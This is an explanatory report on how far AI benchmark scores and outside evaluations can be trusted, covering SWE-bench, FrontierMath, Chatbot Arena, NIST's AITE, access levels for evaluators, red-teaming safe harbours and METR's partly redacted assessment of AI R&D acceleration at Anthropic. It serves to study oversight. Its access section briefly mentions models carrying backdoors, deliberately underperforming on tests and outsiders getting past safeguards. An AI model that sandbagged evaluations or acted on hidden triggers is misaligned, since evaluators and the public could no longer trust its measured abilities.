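A developer also has more reason to look for tests that wrongly fail its models than for tests that wrongly pass them. OpenAI's February audit examined only tasks that a model often failed. In July, the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' labels were conservative. This need not be bias, but an auditor without a competing model would have more incentive to find lenient tests.

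### FrontierMath's funder and its faulty problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with expert mathematicians. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private so that models cannot learn the answers from the internet. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the connection, and OpenAI gave permission only shortly before announcing its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark.

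Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50, which was still in preparation and for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch admitted that many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement, although the contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

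The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke this promise. However, readers had assumed that keeping the problems private protected the benchmark against every developer, and OpenAI had most of the answers.

The 50 withheld solutions offer a partial check. If OpenAI's models had learned from the other 250 solutions, they should do better on those problems than on these 50. The check is weak because 50 problems is a small sample. For a model that solves about half of the problems, a gap would have to exceed roughly 15 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance, even if the two groups were equally difficult.

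FrontierMath kept its standing after the disclosure. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) presents the benchmark's scores to the general public as an indicator of AI progress. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

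Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that all scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Earlier comparisons between models based on FrontierMath were therefore roughly right, but earlier figures for the share of such problems AI could solve were too low. Our World in Data's indicator reports this share, and its data file of 11 June 2026 predates the correction by one day.

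Keeping FrontierMath private protected it from contamination but also meant almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could check its answers for these errors. Epoch's corrections came 19 months after the launch. SWE-bench's faulty tests, by contrast, were public, and several people read them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. A visitor enters a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also used to rank players in sports and games. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote between them is

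1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

In 2025 a group of researchers accused the site of favouring large developers. They sampled its votes from January to March that year and counted the unreleased models taking part under anonymous labels. Meta had 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, Google had 10, and the academic laboratories had none. A developer could see how all its versions scored and release only the best one.

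To show the effect of this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, a developer that competes on the same ranking. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the operator, answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that large companies entered more models because they made more. It also said that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was only noise. This is correct, but the noise was enough to move a model past four others, and people who consult a leaderboard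 mostly look at the rankings.

The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. The researchers originally claimed that it could add 100 points or more. LMArena replied that this number came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary, and objected in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The researchers' paper now reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, based on a simulation that does use Bradley–Terry.

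Much of this gap arises because the two sides simulated different things. LMArena assumed that the versions were identical, so the top score reflected only luck, whereas the researchers assumed that the versions differed in quality, so the top score reflected both quality and luck. LMArena thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best version. That is reasonable if the version Arena voters like most is also the most useful. If it isn't, a developer who tests 27 versions can still pick the one voters like most, while a developer who tests only one cannot.

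Luck can also raise a model's score by more than 11 points while votes are few. The identical Cohere models had 95% margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average, until more votes corrected it.

The researchers also complained about data. Developers receive the requests that users send to their models, and the researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they trained a model on such data, its results on a related test called Arena-Hard improved by up to 112%. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an AI rather than by human votes. The researchers note that Arena-Hard rankings correlate very closely with the site's, but this doesn't guarantee that a gain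 from training on one style of question would carry over to live voters.

LMArena emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this response disappointing because it did not address the complaint that developers can try dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

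By September 2025 it had done so. Under the new policy, LMArena marks a score based on votes from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under the rules of April 2026, Arena, as the company now calls itself, also requires developers who want to publicise a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. It removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Readers still don't learn how many versions a developer tried.

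The dispute did not visibly harm the Arena commercially. LMArena (2026) announced in January that investors had valued it at $1.7 billion, and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that its valuation has since risen. LMArena earns its revenue by selling evaluations to companies, including the developers it ranks.

### Verified scores

When an outside body runs a benchmark itself, people often call the result a verified score. The developer can no longer choose the best of several runs or leave out awkward tasks. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off the model's internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. These steps block the kind of copying that Artificial Analysis found on Pro. Epoch AI also publishes logs, so readers can inspect what a model did.

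Readers still have to trust the outside body's competence. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness and token limits, and the models it retested scored significantly higher, so its earlier verified scores had understated what those models could do.

Verification is stronger when the tasks are also secret. A model cannot have memorised the answers to ARC Prize's unreleased games from the web. But leading models generally run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize can test them only by sending the games to those computers. Readers must therefore trust the developer not to keep the games or train on them, and trust ARC Prize to have designed and scored them properly.

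Governments are beginning to rely on secret tasks too. In October 2026 Scale AI published the results of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US government's AI testing centre (formerly CAISI, now CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions concern knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, and that Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot train on it.

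Scale also made SWE-bench Pro. DualChem may well be better made, since experts curated its questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. An automated process drew Pro's tasks from software projects. But OpenAI and an unpaid individual could expose Pro's faults only because its tasks were public. Scale and the government will have to find any similar faults in DualChem.

### NIST's blind-data programme

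NIST launched a broader scheme in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with suitable unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party and says it eventually wants hundreds of tasks.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tasks that AITE began with. One concerns the control of quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons, and has 641 trials. Another has 10,000 trials on images of human genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 trials on recognising public safety emergencies in images.

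NIST posts the results of every system submitted, along with the name of the organisation that submitted it. If a developer entered 27 versions, NIST would publish all 27 scores, which removes the advantage that private testing offers on Chatbot Arena. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can choose not to enter.

Readers have to trust that NIST guards the data, that the supplier has not shown it to a developer, that the supplier's answers are correct, and that the submitted model matches the product on sale. With 10,000 trials, chance has little effect on a score, so errors in the answer key would matter more, and outsiders cannot check for them. NIST's *AITE FAQ* adds that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and that a published result is not a government endorsement.

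Developers must also trust NIST, since they submit their models to it. NIST says it will protect models and data as "controlled unclassified information", an official category for sensitive material that is not secret. This may not satisfy a company whose model is its most valuable asset. At launch, NIST had results for only one system, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that it lists as "Example Model 1".

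## Who gets access to test the models

NIST can score only the models that developers submit, and other outside evaluators face a similar limit. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers they control and decide who may test a model before release, in what form and for how long. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers have since let more outsiders test their models, but largely at their own discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate".

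An evaluator without early access can wait and test the public product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a poor substitute. The product's safeguards hide some of what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a firm result. The results also come only after the developer has released the model.

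### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with *black-box* access sends requests to a model and reads its answers. Charnock and colleagues also count extras such as a helpful-only version of the model, its written reasoning and a way to switch off the safety filters as black-box access. These let an evaluator find dangerous skills that appear readily and tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it. Black-box testing can't show that a skill is absent, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible requests. It also doesn't reliably find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

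*Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, and may be able to train the model further. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, though only for that exact wording. Further training helps test whether a model that refuses to help still has the dangerous knowledge. Grey-box access gives only limited insight into why a model behaves as it does.

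*White-box* access lets an evaluator read and alter the model's internal activity and see how small changes inside it would affect its output. This gives the best chance of finding a backdoor or catching a model that deliberately underperforms. The evidence for this comes from models anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. Even with complete access to a model, an evaluator needs records and interviews to find out whether the company's staff follow its safety rules.

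### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the extras above | System prompt (standing instructions), topics in the training data, assurances about the developer's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
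| AL2 | Log-probabilities, further training, control over how the model picks its words | How the developer ran its own tests, and settings for tools | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of internal activity, and direct access to the safety filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 working days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

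The levels differ little in how much time they give evaluators. (The paper's text calls the time at AL1 "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with the 20 days in its table.) The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

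The suggested uses are circular because they depend on how much more capable the new model is, which is one of the things the evaluation should establish. A developer that mistakes a large increase in capability for a minor update would give outsiders the level of access least likely to reveal the mistake.

AEF-1, a standard that Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's notice for the launch event, describes the Forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. Transluce presented the launch and is now one of OpenAI's four assessors.

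The standard requires that evaluators have enough *technical access* to assess the characteristic they are testing. At a minimum, they must be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can see its internals. The Forum also recommends letting evaluators train the model further if customers can, since otherwise they would miss what customers could turn it into. Where relevant, evaluators should receive the system prompt, information about training, and the developer's own test results and list of known weaknesses.

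Evaluators also need enough *computing power* to explore and revise their tests, and enough *time* to be thorough. *Analytic autonomy* means that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Without it, a developer could grant full access but still rule out a question it didn't want answered. The remaining condition is *transparency about methods*, which readers need to judge the result.

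Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't spell out when an evaluation needs each kind of access, so a developer and an evaluator could both accept the standard and still disagree about whether "sufficient" access includes log-probabilities. Adan and colleagues add that the standard presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing, and that its drafters came mainly from organisations with the infrastructure to meet it.

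### The security objections

Developers have real reasons to be cautious about granting access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. Google, one of the companies that grants access, helped pay for the project.

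An outsider, or a spy using an outsider's password, might steal the model or learn enough to rebuild it. Someone who can change the model might plant a backdoor or remove its safeguards. Evaluators can also leak material by accident, lose their credentials or keep access after their work ends. Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table below shows part of their matrix.

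| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read outputs | Medium | None listed | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | None listed | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | None listed | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network. That case supports their worry about handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but it is little evidence about the risk of letting an evaluator send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

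The "high" in the top row also depends on whether customers can already use the model. Once a model is on sale, any customer can send it requests and look for ways past its safeguards, so shutting out evaluators would hardly reduce that risk. The objection is stronger for an unreleased model or a helpful-only version, which customers can't use.

Hurel and colleagues answer the objections by proposing controls on access. To prevent theft, a developer can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment from which the evaluator cannot export them. The developer can also log each session and have credentials expire automatically when the work ends. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, while both sides share responsibility for the contractual ones, such as a duty to destroy data. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluator can use many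 grey-box and white-box methods remotely without receiving the weights. They concede that the privacy tools for this probably need to become faster and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model the riskiest kind of access, yet their list of controls has no separate entry for preventing tampering. The nearest control is to confine any further training to an isolated environment. That should remove much of the danger, because an evaluator who alters a separate copy doesn't alter the product, provided the developer never puts the copy into use.

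Hurel and colleagues' framework borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but defines them differently. Charnock and colleagues include the model's raw reasoning and the system prompt in AL1, whereas Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. If a report says only "AL1 access", readers can't tell whether the evaluator saw either.

### Control over the test in twelve African projects

Evaluators need more than a developer's permission. Adan and colleagues examined who controls the resources that evaluations depend on, using a framework with four dimensions. *Power* is control over what a test covers and how it is scored (design authority) and over the computers, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority). *Access* covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, including how long they have them and whether they run the models themselves. *Adequacy* is whether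 the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. *Independence*, in the strict sense described earlier, includes choosing what to test and publishing the findings without anyone else's approval.

The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They narrowed more than 200 candidate sources to 47, and then to 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to judge at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

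In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design. One project tested whether software for reading fetal ultrasound scans worked in African hospitals. Hospitals in five countries supplied the scans, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. The researchers used a single ordinary graphics card, so more hardware would not have given the hospitals control.

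Five projects had African-led designs but no infrastructure of their own. Two were reviews that ran no models. Another was Uhura, a benchmark that the research community Masakhane translated into six African languages. Its team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models online, using access that the companies could have ended. OpenAI, where several co-authors worked, provided free credits.

In the other three, African teams led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure. Only two of the twelve projects reached "high" independence, and neither needed much computing power. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a foundation grant. South African universities used their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to build SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets in five languages.

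No team that controlled only the design achieved more than "partial" independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding also looks uneven in places. Under their rule, using a company's computing credits counts as partial control over infrastructure. They apply this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African firm that used Microsoft credits, but code AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also relied on credits, as having no control. Recoding those two wouldn't change the main pattern, because Lelapa's independence was also only partial.

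### Ten institutes in three joint tests

These patterns might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check, Adan and colleagues looked at a group whose members are mostly rich, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the July guide to best practice. The network had published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. The researchers coded what each of the ten members did in each test it joined, for a total of 29 records.

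| Institute | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran models | Labelling and analysis |
| Australia | Not named | Designed parts, ran models | Designed parts, ran models |
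| France | Not named | New benchmark, labelling and analysis | Designed parts, ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Labelling and analysis | Designed parts, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Labelling and analysis | Labelling and analysis |
| Kenya | Not named | Labelling and analysis | New tasks, labelling and analysis |

Every institute that led a test also ran models in it. There is no record of Canada running a model, even though it is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain who ran them.

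Kenya's case shows most clearly that contributing to a test doesn't bring control over it. In the language exercise, its staff labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent exercise, they contributed ten fraud and phishing tasks that brought regional risks into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the guides for marking the answers and led the analysis. The records also show no right for Kenya to rerun the tasks later, for instance when a new model comes out. France, South Korea and Australia also helped design the agent exercise, and all three ran models.

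In the language exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose weights are available for download. An institute with suitable computers could have run both models without asking Singapore, so developers' secrecy doesn't explain this division of work, at least in that exercise. Adan and colleagues therefore recommend that each participant get direct access to models and computing power, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately and reuse what it helped to build.

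The study relies on public documents, but most contracts with companies are private. "None recorded" means only that a report doesn't mention an institute running a model, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The pilot's report names only its three leaders. The documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in languages. Two of the three joint tests are also among the twelve African projects because Kenya took part, so the joint tests are not a fully independent check on the African findings.

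### Testing without an invitation

A researcher who has no agreement with the developer can still test a public model as an ordinary customer. But trying to defeat its safeguards may break the terms of service, even if the researcher aims to report the weakness. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Honest testing can also look like an attack, because running a benchmark may take thousands of systematic requests, which Hurel and colleagues list as a way of copying a model.

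Suspending a researcher's account can stop a test halfway or prevent a rerun after a critic questions the result. The risk of suspension also gives researchers a reason to avoid tests whose findings could annoy the company, and readers cannot know which tests researchers skipped for that reason.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) This would protect people who already have access, but it wouldn't give them log-probabilities or an unreleased model. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so a developer could make protection conditional on conduct, such as reporting dangerous findings privately and promptly. Hurel and colleagues similarly suggest contracts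 that pair safe-harbour clauses with a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. However, their framework covers evaluators the developer has already let in, so uninvited researchers have no such contract.

Developers mostly offer permission to people they approve. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that gives outside researchers access to their models. According to Adan and colleagues, who checked the published terms in December 2025, researchers in both must apply again for further access and remain bound by the company's usage policy. None of the commercial programmes they reviewed discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted security researchers use more permissive models. This removes some obstacles to their testing, but only in cybersecurity. A safe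 harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed would also cover researchers the company had never approved.

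## Verdicts whose evidence is not published

Even an evaluator with excellent access may be unable to publish its evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

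The pace matters for safety because, as METR warns, AI systems that greatly speed up the development of their successors could suddenly produce extreme and risky capabilities. Outsiders who see only public launches would learn of such a change late.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's records

The main report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team that interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power, its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models.

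According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR received more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor was given use of the unreleased models. It therefore worked more like an auditor examining a company's books than a laboratory running tests, and it might not have noticed if Anthropic had scored one of its own models wrongly.

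The unreleased models affected the conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the newest are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no other change in pace. The internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

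### How METR arrived at "about twice"

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis change the estimate by more than the interval suggests.

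| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The figures in the second row depend on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, because stretching or compressing the difficulty scale changes how fast the scores appear to rise. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't distinguish a slight acceleration from a near-tripling. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

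The "about twice" figure is a judgement. It compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to well-defined tasks. METR acknowledges considerable disagreement within the team, and says that most of those who worked on the project now hold this view. They relied partly on evidence that the public can't see.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It is less certain about what does. It attributes about 80% of the increase in October 2026 to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

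In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure could be roughly consistent with a doubling of overall speed. If half the time on a project goes to human work and half to waiting for computers, making the human work 12 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8.

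Most worryingly, METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident in its current view. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see the reasoning behind the forecast.

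### What Anthropic removed

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they covered.

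These statements let readers distinguish reports that would otherwise look equally well supported. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In the November report, METR also said it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, but the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic still let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely.

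The redactions do more damage here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so competent readers might have drawn different conclusions from it. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put the evidence together. The public cannot weigh it for themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so METR says they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

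Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had complete independence in forming them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

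This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training technique that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for a measurement that shows how much faster something has become without showing how, although even knowing that an approach works can help a rival. The commercial and safety reasons apply to much the same material, so readers can't easily tell which one explains a redaction. Anthropic would want to keep a valuable technique secret even if publishing it were safe. METR has seen the redacted material and could say which reason applies where, but according to Brinsa it recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

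### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reader can miss when a company publishes a conclusion without the figures behind it. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR read both the public report and a private version.

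The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same day. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

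Anthropic's best guess of 1.97 is below two, but no measurement of this kind is accurate to 0.03, as the 1.5-to-2.8 interval on the later benchmark analysis shows. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording was defensible as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company felt.

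The difference affected what outsiders could conclude about Anthropic's own warning system. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' main report and Anthropic's policy and thought it looked as though the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". She was judging months later, after Anthropic had trained more models, so her view does not contradict METR's more cautious one about July.

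### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A follow-up Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another person said the main obstacle was that, to assess a risk, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

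On 14 October METR published its approach to risk assessment, which proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Employees may be less candid with a manager in the room, and a warning about a model is of little use if it appears after the company has finished training the next one.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the parties set the categories of redaction in advance. The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk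 assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the architecture of the models.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None |
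| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The November assessment did not test these terms. It began before the embedded arrangement, McCandlish describes the two as separate, and it let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", not just the narrow categories announced in October. The new terms may still leave much hidden. Clubic reports that Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and evidence about the pace of research is likely to include both. METR could then use its right to object to tell readers that it considered a redaction excessive, but they would have to take its word for that too.

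The agreement also prevents everyone else at METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, from seeing the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the colleagues best placed to find mistakes in the team's reasoning cannot check it.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner reports to a regulator, which can see the evidence and order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR reports to a public that may not see the evidence and has no such power.

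If Mother Jones is right that OpenAI kept the final say over much of what its four assessors could examine, the company could shape their conclusions without redacting anything, because even an evaluator free to publish everything can't report on records it never saw.

### How far a bare verdict should move a reader

A verdict can be worth something even when a reader knows nothing about how the evaluator reached it. Suppose an evaluator says "safe" in 80% of cases in which a model really is safe and in 20% of cases in which it is not. The *likelihood ratio* of a "safe" verdict is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

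odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio.

A reader who gave the model a 50% chance of being safe starts with odds of 1 to 1. A "safe" verdict raises these to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. For an "unsafe" verdict, the ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or one quarter.

| Probability of "safe" before the verdict | After a "safe" verdict | After an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
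| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

Two readers can therefore trust the same evaluator equally and still disagree after hearing its verdict, because they began with different opinions. The effect of the verdict also depends heavily on the evaluator's error rates. If the evaluator said "safe" in 60% of unsafe cases instead of 20%, the ratio would be only 1.33, and a 50% probability would rise to 57%. An evaluator that always says "safe" has a ratio of 1, so its verdict gives readers no reason to change their estimate.

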